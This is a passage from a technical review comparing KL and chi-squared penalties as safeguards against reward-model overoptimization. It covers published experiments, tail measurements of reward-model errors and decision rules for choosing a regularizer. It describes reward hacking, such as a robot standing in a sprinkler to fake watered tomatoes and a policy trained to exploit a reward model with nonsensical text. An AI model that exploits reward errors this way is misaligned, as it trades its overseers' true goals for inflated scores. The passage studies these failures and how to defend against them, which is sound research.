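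If the training code works that way, the gradient of the KL term for one response is λ(1 − 1/w) times the gradient of its log-probability. The part with the 1 averages to zero over the policy's own responses, and the part with 1/w becomes an average over the reference model's responses. This leaves the gradient of −E₀[log w], which is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. By the same calculation, the chi-squared term gives half the gradient of the chi-squared divergence plus the gradient of this reversed KL divergence.

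The reversed KL divergence gives very little protection against rare, overrated responses. If a response has become 1,000 times more likely than it was under the reference model, an ordinary KL penalty pushes against it with a strength of 6.9λ relative to a response whose probability hasn't changed (6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000). The strength is just under λ for the reversed penalty, and can never exceed λ however large w becomes. For the chi-squared term as written, it is about 1,000λ.

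The optimal policies differ just as much. Under the reversed penalty, the optimal weight is w = λ/(c − U), where c is a constant slightly above the highest score. If a single response scores ten standard deviations above the average and λ is five standard deviations, the optimal policy gives that response about half of the probability, no matter how rare it was. Exponential tilting with the same coefficient would make it only about seven times as likely. The KL runs that collapsed may therefore have used a weaker safeguard than the KL penalty analysed in earlier sections.

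The bottom rows of the table may show another effect of gradients. A very strong penalty should keep the policy at the reference model, which scores 16.37. With a coefficient of 0.8, the gold reward was 0.12 below that score under KL and 0.24 below it under chi-squared. The optimum of either objective doesn't explain a decline that persists as the coefficient grows. Noisy gradient estimates could explain it, since a large coefficient also multiplies the noise in the penalty.

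### Traffic, pandemics, insulin and tomatoes

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the penalties in four simulated environments in which a policy acts over many steps. One is the traffic simulation with the blocked on-ramps. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political downsides of some decisions. In the glucose simulation, the policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy gives more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. The last environment is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but can instead stand in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes appear watered.

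An *action penalty* compares how likely the trained policy and the reference policy are to take each action in a given situation. An *occupancy penalty* compares how often they get into each situation (state occupancy) or how often they take each action in each situation (state-action occupancy). A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step differs little from it in its actions, but over many steps the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range.

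The table shows the median true reward over five seeds at the best coefficient. Higher numbers are better, and traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Action: chi-squared | Action: KL | State: chi-squared | State: KL | State-action: chi-squared | State-action: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.33 | −2.18 | −1.34 | −1.15 | −1.25 |
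| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −10.24 | −11.17 | −11.73 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −74.8 | −73.4 | −54.7 | −58.4 | −47.6 | −48.9 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.24 | 6.33 | 9.07 | 7.62 | 9.17 | 7.32 |

These values for the two KL occupancy penalties in the tomato environment are the best in the paper's full results. Its summary table gives 7.07 and 6.86 instead, which makes the advantage of chi-squared look larger than it was.

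Chi-squared did better in all four environments with state-action penalties, but KL did slightly better in three of the four with action penalties. With state penalties, each won twice. KL's win in the traffic environment is uncertain because the standard deviation across its seeds was 22.6, which means at least one run failed badly.

In the pandemic environment, chi-squared regularization gained 22 percent less than KL over the reference policy (1.58 versus 2.02), but much of the difference may be luck. Taking the best of many noisy results overstates how good a method is, and the overstatement grows with the number of results. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 coefficients for KL and only 7 for chi-squared. The results for the seven largest KL coefficients varied between −11.03 and −10.24 without a trend, and their average, −10.67, was almost exactly the best chi-squared result.

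The state-action results for traffic and glucose are precise enough to reveal a 10 percent loss, which would have been more than two standard errors in the traffic simulation and more than five in the glucose simulation. Chi-squared instead gained about 10 percent more than KL in traffic and 5 percent more in glucose. But these proxies fail systematically when a policy moves too far from the reference policy, and the Gaussian calculation does not cover such errors. Without a penalty, the glucose policy's true reward was −599, about eight times as bad as the reference policy's.

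The occupancy runs didn't use an exact chi-squared penalty either. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output as an estimate of log w. The chi-squared penalty exponentiates that estimate, so the penalty can become very large. To keep training stable, they capped the penalty and, when estimating the divergence, discarded the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end. When they removed the cap, numerical errors stopped the training.

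### Preference training on a fixed dataset

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO, the corresponding method with a KL penalty, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, already fine-tuned on the task, on about 93,000 pairs of summaries. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries with those in the dataset for 512 posts. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three seeds.

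| Coefficient β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the first row, which Huang and colleagues consider the standard setup for DPO, the two methods differ by 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. The table doesn't include the reference model's win rate. If it were 35 percent, DPO would have gained about 21 points, and losing 10 percent of that gain would be a difference of 2.1 points, which is too small for the experiment to have detected.

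χPO is far ahead in the other rows. These rows show that χPO tolerates long training and small coefficients much better than DPO does, but not that DPO would lose if it were tuned equally well. The win rates come from the end of training, although DPO peaked after about half a pass through the data and then declined. Larger coefficients might also have helped DPO, but the comparison covers only two values. Each row again compares the methods at equal β, where Huang and colleagues report that χPO stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence.

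The χPO runs also had an advantage in tuning. Huang and colleagues found that large density ratios could make training unstable, so they added two parameters, one for how much KL penalty to mix in and one for the order of the divergence, and searched over four combinations. Judging by the settings they list, only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes used a true chi-squared term. The other five used a Rényi divergence of order 1.25, which is weaker than chi-squared and stronger than KL.

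For high scores, a penalty of order 1.25 makes the weights grow like the fourth power of the score instead of linearly, which is much closer to exponential tilting. With Gaussian scores and weak optimization, its loss is only one sixteenth that of linear reweighting at equal KL divergence. Mixing in some KL penalty also reduces the loss. Among policies with the same proxy gain, linear reweighting has the smallest chi-squared divergence, so any policy with a larger KL divergence also has a larger sum of the two. The policy that minimizes the sum therefore can't have a larger KL divergence than linear reweighting. Even with perfectly Gaussian errors and very precise measurements, most of these runs would have shown a smaller loss than the one calculated for pure chi-squared.

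The result is still useful to a developer who would use χPO as Huang and colleagues did. Their adjusted method matched DPO where DPO worked well and avoided DPO's collapse elsewhere, though it used a compromise between the two penalties.

### Choosing among sampled answers

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism, which applies linear reweighting at run time. They tested both on GSM8K (elementary school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics), and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test). They measured true value by whether the answer was correct, so these results don't depend on a gold reward model that might be wrong.

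The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference model, Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-N always used N = 8,192 samples, while InferenceTimePessimism used at most that many, with its best coefficient.

| Reward model | GSM8K: pessimism | GSM8K: best-of-N | MMLU: pessimism | MMLU: best-of-N | MATH: pessimism | MATH: best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.87 | −5.61 | −0.71 | −5.61 | 3.41 | 3.32 |
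| GEMMA-RM (2B) | 5.61 | 4.10 | 14.29 | 7.57 | 18.36 | 15.36 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | 12.03 | 12.12 | 24.48 | 25.41 | 41.47 | 41.74 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | 12.44 | 13.12 | 21.12 | 16.20 | 26.72 | 21.72 |

InferenceTimePessimism was ahead of Best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons. Best-of-N was ahead in the other four, which were LLAMA-RM on all three tasks and ARMO-RM on GSM8K. There, InferenceTimePessimism lost between 0.6 and 5.2 percent of the lift. The margins of error were about 1 point on GSM8K and between 4 and 6 points on the other tasks. On GSM8K with LLAMA-RM, a 10 percent loss would be 1.2 points, roughly the combined margin of error of the two methods. Both methods drew on the same pool of 20,000 answers per question, so some of the error probably cancels.

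LLAMA-RM produced the largest lift on two of the three tasks and close to the largest on the other. With LLAMA-RM, the two methods were almost equal, as we would expect if linear reweighting loses little performance when the reward model is good. However, the experiment's design also makes a large loss unlikely. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring answer in the sample keeps any weight, so InferenceTimePessimism becomes best-of-N. A search over β that includes very small values can therefore do no worse than best-of-8,192, apart from noise and gaps in the grid.

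Best-of-N was not tuned in this way. With N = 8,192, its KL divergence from the reference model is about 8 nats, which is very strong optimization for a reward model as weak as OASST. Huang and colleagues found that on GSM8K with OASST, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while that of InferenceTimePessimism rose and then levelled off. A developer who tuned N would stop near the peak, so at least part of the 6.5-point gap in the first row comes from comparing a tuned method with an untuned one. InferenceTimePessimism keeps the advantage that the theory predicts, which is that extra samples do no harm once β is set.

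This experiment also leaves out exponential tilting. In the Gaussian calculation, best-of-n lost nearly as much as linear reweighting at moderate strength, so even a tie between them would be weak evidence about how either compares with a KL penalty.

### Rényi penalties and stretched scores

Zhang and colleagues came closest to including a light-tailed control. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model gave the proxy score, and a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the gold reward. The penalty was the Rényi divergence, with orders from 1 (KL) to 10. At order 2, the optimal policy is again linear reweighting.

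To make the scores heavy-tailed, the experiments raise each score's absolute value to the power κ and keep its sign, with κ equal to 1, 6, 8 or 10. This keeps the responses in the same order but stretches the extremes. With κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. The runs with κ = 1 use the original scores as a control.

With κ above 1, the gold reward under a KL penalty first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model, while the proxy score generally kept rising. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 and above, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they instead added heavy-tailed random noise to the scores. When they trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in a reward model, a Rényi penalty kept that model's scores in closer agreement with an independent reward model than KL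 did.

Zhang and colleagues report that proxy and gold reward clearly separate under KL only when κ is above 1. The control therefore supports the idea that the KL penalty failed because of the stretched tails rather than something else in the training setup. They present the results as curves and discuss their shape, but don't estimate how much gold reward is lost with the higher orders when κ = 1.

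Even with precise readings of those curves, it would be hard to judge how much the order-2 penalty reduces the proxy gain, because every run used β = 1. If the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a KL penalty with β = 1 allows a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation, while an order-2 penalty with the same β allows about 0.65. The gain is therefore about 35 percent smaller at equal β, but it would be less than 10 percent smaller at equal KL divergence.

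Plotting reward against divergence avoids this problem only if all the curves use the same divergence. Shifting a Gaussian score distribution up by one standard deviation gives a Rényi divergence of order α from the original equal to α/2, which is 0.5 at order 1 and 5 at order 10. If each curve were plotted against the divergence of its own order, the higher orders would seem to need far more divergence for the same gain.

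The stretching may also have changed how strong the optimization was. Raising standard Gaussian scores to the eighth power multiplies their standard deviation by about 1,400, so β = 1 would become a very weak penalty relative to the scores. GRPO implementations usually rescale the scores within each group, which would undo much of this. A cleaner test would rescale the transformed scores to a fixed variance before training, so that only the shape of the tail changed.

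Zhang and colleagues evaluated each checkpoint on 128 prompts, which also limits the precision of the comparison. With one response per prompt and independent samples, the standard error of the difference between two policies is about 0.125 standard deviations of the gold reward. If KL raised the gold reward by one standard deviation, a loss of 10 percent of that gain would be 0.1 standard deviations, which is smaller than the standard error. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints and comparing responses to the same prompts would reduce this error, but the orders would still have to be compared at the same KL divergence.

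### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares the two penalties at equal KL divergence with errors known to be Gaussian, and no other published study appears to have done so. The 11 percent figure is therefore a mathematical result that nobody has tested on a language model. The evidence for protection comes from experiments in which the penalties also differed in strength or in how carefully the researchers tuned them.

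The missing experiment would take fairly little compute, since it doesn't require any training. A researcher could draw responses from a reference model, treat a strong reward model's scores as true value, and add independent Gaussian noise to create the proxy score. Both optimal policies are reweightings of the same responses, so the researcher could adjust the coefficients until the KL divergences matched, then compare the average true values. With equal amounts of signal and noise, roughly Gaussian true values and a KL divergence of about 1 nat, the predicted difference is 0.10 standard deviations of true value. Measuring it to within two standard errors would take about 7,500 responses, fewer than the 20,000 that Huang and colleagues generated for each question.

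The same pool could then be used to test the assumptions one at a time. Replacing the Gaussian noise with heavy-tailed noise of equal variance would show how quickly the ranking of the penalties reverses, and replacing it with the errors of a small reward model would show which kind of noise is closer to practice. Reweighting can't capture the gradient effects of training, but it would isolate the effect of each penalty's optimum, which the existing training experiments don't do.

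## Measurements of the tails of real reward models

Reward scores on ordinary responses usually look light-tailed, so practitioners mostly seem to be in the case where chi-squared regularization helps least. But newer measurements suggest that errors depend on true value, in which case a light tail doesn't ensure that a KL penalty does better. The samples are also too small to rule out the rare, hugely overrated responses that make a KL penalty fail.

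### Reading a tail from a sample

A *normal quantile plot* compares sorted scores with the values that a Gaussian sample of the same size would typically contain. As an example, we use two made-up samples of nine scores that differ only in their largest score.

| Normal quantile | −1.28 | −0.84 | −0.52 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
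| Sample B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 9.0 |

Sample A lies close to a straight line when plotted against Gaussian quantiles, as Gaussian data should. In sample B, the last point is far above the line. An upper tail heavier than a Gaussian's makes the right end of the plot curve upward. An *exponential quantile plot* works the same way but uses quantiles of the exponential distribution, the benchmark in the definition of a heavy tail.

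The *Hill estimator* turns the top of the sample into a number. Sort the scores from the largest, x₁, downward and choose how many of them, k, to count as the tail. Then

H = average of log(xᵢ / xₖ₊₁) over i = 1, …, k

For a power law of index α, H is close to 1/α whatever the value of k, so analysts plot H against k and look for a flat stretch. If the tail is light, H instead shrinks toward zero as k falls and the cutoff rises.

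| k | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, sample A | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| H, sample B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.17 |

Sample A appears light-tailed. Because of one score, sample B is flat at 0.55 for k = 4 and k = 3, which would imply a power law of index 1.8 with infinite variance.

The estimator has two other weaknesses for this purpose. First, H depends on where a reward model's zero lies, which is arbitrary because people's preferences between responses determine only differences in score. Adding 10 to every score in sample A lowers H at k = 3 from 0.21 to 0.04. Second, H settles at a positive value only for power laws. A lognormal tail is heavy enough to defeat a KL penalty, but its H still drifts toward zero, though more slowly than a Gaussian's.

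*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes an alternative that avoids the first weakness by fitting a *generalized Pareto distribution* to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. The distribution's shape parameter is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential-like tails and negative for bounded tails. Lognormal tails also have a shape of zero, so this method can't determine whether a tail is heavy in the sense that matters for KL either.

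### An early measurement

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of at most 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens looked approximately Gaussian. Starling's were ambiguous, with a slight right skew and a heavier tail than a Gaussian. The exponential plot contained an outlier, and H was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. That value alone means little, because Gaussian scores measured from their mean give an H of about 0.21 for the top 5 percent, 0.13 for the top 1 percent and 0.08 for the top 0.1 percent.

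On the model-written text, Starling's scores were left-skewed, their normal plot was approximately straight, and H never stabilized. The most useful finding is that the exponential plot bent downward, which means the observed tail fell faster than an exponential. Model-written text is also much closer to what a reference model produces in practice than random tokens are.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for high scores that sampling would miss. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score, on 133-token inputs to Starling. The best input scored about 2.57 points above Llama's average. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time and otherwise copied Llama would raise the average score by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With Gaussian scores, the same divergence could raise the average by five standard deviations.

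That is roughly 520 nats of KL divergence per point of reward. For catastrophic Goodhart, this ratio has to fall toward zero as the score rises. Llama gives the string a probability of about exp(−1340), or 10 nats per token, close to what picking tokens at random would give. A string this improbable would need to score more than 1,300 points above average to bring the ratio down to one nat per point. But a policy could favour a whole class of high-scoring strings, and its KL divergence would then depend on the total probability of the class rather than that of a single string. The search therefore doesn't show that high scores always require this much divergence.

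### Newer reward models

Zhang and colleagues plotted the scores of their 0.5-billion-parameter reward model before stretching them, and the distribution looked close to Gaussian. They note that open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data, which is why they had to create heavy tails artificially.

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) studies Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a stronger and more recent reward model, on answers to questions from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. In nine score distributions, chosen to check two earlier examples, the bulk was skewed and had several peaks, but a Gaussian curve fitted the top 20 percent well. In the earlier examples, the tail's quantile plots were almost perfectly straight. These results are weaker evidence of a Gaussian tail than they seem, because sorted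 scores and sorted quantiles rise together by construction, which makes the fit nearly always good, and because most scores in the top 20 percent are only moderately high.

The largest measurement is in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), which used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems were in mathematics, formal proof and programming, where a checker can tell whether an answer is correct. For one language model's answers to MATH problems, the paper fitted several distributions to the scores of correct and incorrect responses separately and tested the fits with the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails.

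With the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, a Gaussian passed the test for 23 percent of the sets of incorrect answers. Student's t, which allows heavy tails on both sides, passed for 27 percent, and a skewed Gaussian for 43 percent. Allowing heavy tails therefore improved the fit very little compared with allowing asymmetry. Many sets fitted none of the three, so the scores are not exactly Gaussian, but the misfit isn't evidence of heavy tails.

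*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but all of them are light by the definition used for KL, because the paper first rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. It then estimated a tail index for each prompt from 1,024 responses by applying the Hill formula to each score's distance from 1, so a "heavy" tail means that many responses score close to the maximum. The spread between prompts is still informative, although each estimate used only about 32 top scores and so has a standard error of nearly a fifth of its value.

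### How deep a sample reaches

A sample of n responses contains little information about events rarer than one in n. A policy that produced only the top 1/n of responses would have a KL divergence of log n nats, so log n is a natural measure of how far into the tail the sample reaches.

| Measurement | Responses | Depth, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, model-written text | 16,000 in total | 9.7 |
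| Yano and colleagues | 10,000 per problem | 9.2 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1,024 per prompt | 6.9 |

The first row also pools responses to different openings, but a policy is optimized separately for each prompt. If a few prompts have unusually variable scores, the pooled tail can look heavy even if each prompt's tail is light. A large pool can also hide a few heavy-tailed prompts.

Strong optimization quickly reaches this depth in the tail. If scores are Gaussian, a policy tilted by 7.4 nats has an average score that only one in 16,000 reference responses exceeds, so half of its output scores higher than almost anything in the sample.

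Even weak optimization can be unsafe if the unseen part of the tail contains a large error. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a million, scoring it 20 standard deviations above average. A sample of 16,000 would miss that response 98 percent of the time, and every plot would then look Gaussian. Exponential tilting with β equal to one standard deviation, which would produce a KL divergence of only half a nat on the Gaussian scores, gives the response more than 99 percent of the probability. Linear reweighting tuned for the same gain on the Gaussian scores gives the response about 0.003 percent.

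Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem at small n. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that if two reward models agree except on the top fraction δ of responses, the average true value of best-of-n differs between them by at most nδ times the range of true value. For n = 1,000 and the one-in-a-million defect, the bound is 0.1% of the range. A developer can therefore check the tail to about the depth best-of-n will use, but can't do the same for training with a KL penalty, because exponential weights don't limit that depth.

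The same paper shows how a heavy tail can be mistaken for a light one. In simulations with bounded true value, best-of-n deteriorated within 512 samples when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the errors are still heavy-tailed, but true value kept rising throughout.

### Telling value from error

The theorems depend on the error, but Kwa and colleagues plot only the score. They treat a light-tailed score as strong evidence that the error is light-tailed too. A long-tailed score would be harder to interpret, because KL has its largest advantage over chi-squared if the tail is real value but fails if the tail is error. Only reliable judgments of the top-scoring responses, or *gold labels*, can distinguish the two cases.

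Few labels may be enough when the tail is very long. Suppose the top responses score ten standard deviations above average. Their true values are also far above average if the scores are right, and ordinary if the scores are wrong, so labelling a handful would usually show which is the case. Most of the effort goes into generating enough responses to find them.

Gui and colleagues used gold labels in this way. For each prompt, they ranked the responses by score and compared the average true value of the top-ranked ones with the average for the prompt. They applied this to public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model. Failures at the top were rare, and all were in code generation. But 32 responses reach a depth of only 3.5 nats, far less than the score samples in the table reach.

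They also generated 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given the question, accuracy never showed a statistically clear decline as n grew. The one clear failure was with a reward model called Tulu, when it was given the MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The 1 percent of answers that Tulu scored highest were 5.4 points more accurate than average when it was given the questions, but 3.1 points less accurate than average when it was not.

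Gold labels can also show the error tail directly. If value means correctness, all incorrect answers to a problem have the same true value, so any variation in their scores is error. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the fraction of these scores above each level. The fits by Yano and colleagues to the scores of incorrect answers therefore come closer to measuring the error tail than anything in the earlier work, and they show little sign of heavy tails.

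### Light-tailed errors that depend on value

The labelled data depart from the Gaussian model in a different way, because the error isn't independent of true value. Yano and colleagues summarize 18 combinations of reward model and dataset. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, but incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Across individual problems and reward models, both were true in 71 percent of cases. The error is therefore more variable when true value is low.

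This can reverse the ranking of the penalties without any heavy tail. Take RAMO, one of the six reward models, on MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B. Correct answers averaged −5.4 with a variance of 3.7, and incorrect ones averaged −7.3 with a variance of 6.9. Suppose these figures describe a single problem and the scores in each group are Gaussian. Exponential tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

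exp(1.9/β − 3.2/2β²)

where 1.9 is the difference in averages and 3.2 the difference in variances. The best β is about 1.7, which multiplies the odds by 1.76. Below β = 0.84, the policy is less accurate than the reference model. Linear reweighting does best with a threshold near −5.5, which multiplies the odds by 2.13. If the reference model is right 20 percent of the time, the best KL policy is right 31 percent of the time and the best chi-squared policy 35 percent.

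Both penalties use their best coefficient here, so unequal tuning doesn't explain the difference. Exponential tilting does worse because it puts too much weight on scores above about −3.2, where a higher score is evidence against correctness. Linear reweighting also fails eventually if the threshold keeps rising.

The calculation probably exaggerates the problem for real reward models. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed downward, so part of their extra variance comes from very low scores, which do no harm. Yano and colleagues also report that overall accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 samples for four of the reward models. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen3, overall accuracy rose from 33 percent at 32 samples to 39 percent at 8,192, but on the subset of problems where more samples eventually hurt, accuracy fell from 16 to 5 percent.

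Kwa and colleagues suggest that gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' study because error and value are dependent, as responses with high error may also have features people dislike. They leave open two other explanations, that a better search might find heavy tails or that the reward models in the earlier study may have had heavy-tailed errors. The OpenAssistant reward model that lowered GSM8K accuracy in Huang and colleagues' best-of-N runs was the same size as the one whose scores on random tokens looked Gaussian, so such scores are evidently weak evidence of how a reward model will perform on mathematical answers.

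### Tails after the policy moves

Training also changes which part of the tail matters. If scores have an exponential tail of rate 1, tilting with β = 2 doubles the typical excess over any high cutoff. If a developer then uses the new policy as the reference model for another round, that round starts with a longer tail than the one originally measured.

Zhang and colleagues observed a more drastic change when they trained a policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the same reward model whose top scores had looked Gaussian on AIME answers. They passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, which has a different vocabulary, so the policy could earn high scores with nonsensical text. To measure the tail, they averaged exp(a × score) for increasing values of a and compared the result with the value for a Gaussian. Under a KL penalty, the average grew faster than the Gaussian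 value. The excess was smaller with a Rényi penalty of order 2, whose optimum is linear reweighting, and smaller still with order 4.

Growth faster than a Gaussian's doesn't prove that the tail is heavy, because an exponential tail or a second cluster of high scores would also produce it. The attack also gave the policy a way to reach the reward model that an ordinary chatbot wouldn't have. Still, a reward model can look light-tailed on the responses a reference model normally writes but have a much longer upper tail on those that optimization finds.

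## Choosing a regularizer when the error tail is unknown

The two policies in the worked example with Gaussian scores both have a KL divergence of 0.977 nats. Tilting has β = 0.715 and a true gain of 1.398h. Linear reweighting has β = 0.2, a threshold at the average score and a true gain of 1.253h, about 10 percent less. Now suppose the developer has overlooked that one response in a million is only average in quality but gets a reward model score B standard deviations above the mean.

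If the developer keeps both coefficients, tilting multiplies that response's probability by exp(1.398B − 0.977), before renormalizing, and linear reweighting multiplies it by about 2.5B. The response then makes up about 3 percent of the tilted policy's output at B = 8, 31 percent at B = 10, and 88 percent at B = 12. Under linear reweighting, it makes up 0.0025 percent at B = 10. Tilting loses its whole advantage when the response makes up 10.3 percent of the output, at a B of about 9.

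This break-even point depends on how common the overrated response is. Each tenfold drop in frequency raises it by 1.65 standard deviations, so it is 5.7 for one response in 10,000 and 14 for one in a billion. The break-even point is lower when the response is more harmful. With h = 0.5 and a frequency of one in a million, it is 7.2 if the response's true value is ten standard deviations below average, and 5.7 if it is a hundred below.

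A developer could also hold the KL divergence fixed instead of the coefficient. They can measure the divergence from the policy's own samples without knowing the true value. The table shows what happens to tilting in each case. Linear reweighting gains 1.25h in every row.

| B | Share of output, fixed coefficient | True gain, fixed coefficient | Share of output, fixed KL | True gain, fixed KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
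| 8 | 2.6% | 1.36h | 1.5% | 1.29h |
| 9 | 9.9% | 1.26h | 2.7% | 1.19h |
| 10 | 31% | 0.97h | 3.9% | 1.08h |
| 12 | 88% | 0.17h | 5.5% | 0.90h |

Holding the KL divergence fixed prevents the collapse at B = 12, but it lowers the break-even from 9.0 to 8.4. The overrated response is so rare that giving it even a few percent of the output adds a lot of divergence. At B = 10, its 3.9 percent share of the output accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.98 nats, which leaves less for improving ordinary responses.

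### Three ways to decide

Tilting is far better if the very high score is right, whereas so far it has always been a mistake. The next table gives the true gain in standard deviations of the score, with h = 0.5, B = 10 and fixed coefficients.

| The one-in-a-million response | Tilting | Linear reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't exist | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Is average | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Is as good as its score | 3.55 | 0.63 |
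| Is as bad as its score is good | −2.58 | 0.63 |

A *minimax* rule picks the policy with the best worst case, which is linear reweighting whether or not the last row is possible. A *minimax-regret* rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the better one in a given row. If the last row is impossible, this rule picks tilting, whose largest regret is 0.14, against 2.93 for linear reweighting. If the last row is possible, tilting's largest regret rises to 3.21, and the rule narrowly picks linear reweighting.

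If the response would be average, linear reweighting has the higher expected value at B = 10 only if the developer thinks there is at least a 34 percent chance that the response exists. This threshold drops to 12 percent at B = 12, but it never falls below 10 percent, because tilting can't lose more than its entire gain. The threshold is much lower if the response would be harmful. For a very large B, it is about 1 percent when the response's true value is ten standard deviations below average, and 0.1 percent when it is a hundred below.

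The chance that the score is right matters just as much. If the response exists at B = 10 and is either as good as its score or average, tilting has the higher expected value when the chance that it is good exceeds 5 percent. If it would otherwise be as bad as its score is good, that chance has to exceed 52 percent. So under expected value, the case for chi-squared regularization depends mostly on how much harm a rare overrated response can do. That harm is much greater for an agent that can delete a database than for a writing assistant whose worst failures are useless answers.

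If the reward errors could be anything, every departure from the reference model might lower true value, so minimax would rule out any optimization. Minimax is useful only with a limited set of possible errors, and each penalty corresponds to one such set.

### Which errors each penalty allows for

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that maximizing a penalized score is the same as maximizing the score against an imagined adversary, who may change the scores within a set that the penalty defines. For a KL penalty, the adversary may reduce each score by an amount Δ (negative where the score rises), provided that

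E₀[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

For every change in this set, the policy's true value is at least its penalized score. The worst change for a given policy is Δ = β log w under KL and, apart from a constant, Δ = 2β(w − 1) under chi-squared. With the coefficients of the worked example, a response that has become 1,000 times more likely could be overrated by about 5 standard deviations under KL and about 400 under chi-squared.

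An error X outside the set lowers the guarantee but doesn't remove it. With KL, the guarantee falls by β log E₀[exp(X/β)], the term that made the worst-case KL bound useless under heavy tails. With chi-squared, it falls by at most the mean of X plus 1/(4β) times its variance. The table applies these formulas to the worked example.

| Error | Reduction in guarantee, KL | Reduction in guarantee, chi-squared |
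|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| One response in a million, overrated by 8 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| One response in a million, overrated by 10 | 0.56 | 0.0001 |
| One response in a million, overrated by 20 | 10.1 | 0.0005 |

Neither penalty is more cautious across the board. KL handles ordinary Gaussian noise more cheaply, and chi-squared handles rare, extreme errors more cheaply.

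A two-action example in Brekelmans and colleagues' paper supports the same conclusion. Once the policy became deterministic, a divergence of order 3, which penalizes large density ratios even more than chi-squared (order 2) does, allowed for a smaller set of reward changes than KL did. If the reference policy takes the two actions equally often, the density ratio w can't exceed 2, so there are no rare responses to justify a steeper penalty.

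### Penalties between KL and chi-squared

The developer can choose a regularizer between the two extremes by using a Rényi penalty, whose weights grow like (U − t)^(1/(α − 1)). This gives nearly exponential tilting when α is close to 1 and linear reweighting when α = 2. When α is large, it approaches a plain threshold that weights all surviving responses equally.

χPO mixes the two divergences directly. Huang and colleagues needed some KL penalty because a pure chi-squared optimum gives some responses zero probability, and the training method has to recover a response's reward from its probability. In their general version, the penalty is β times half the chi-squared divergence plus γβ times the KL divergence, and the optimal policy satisfies

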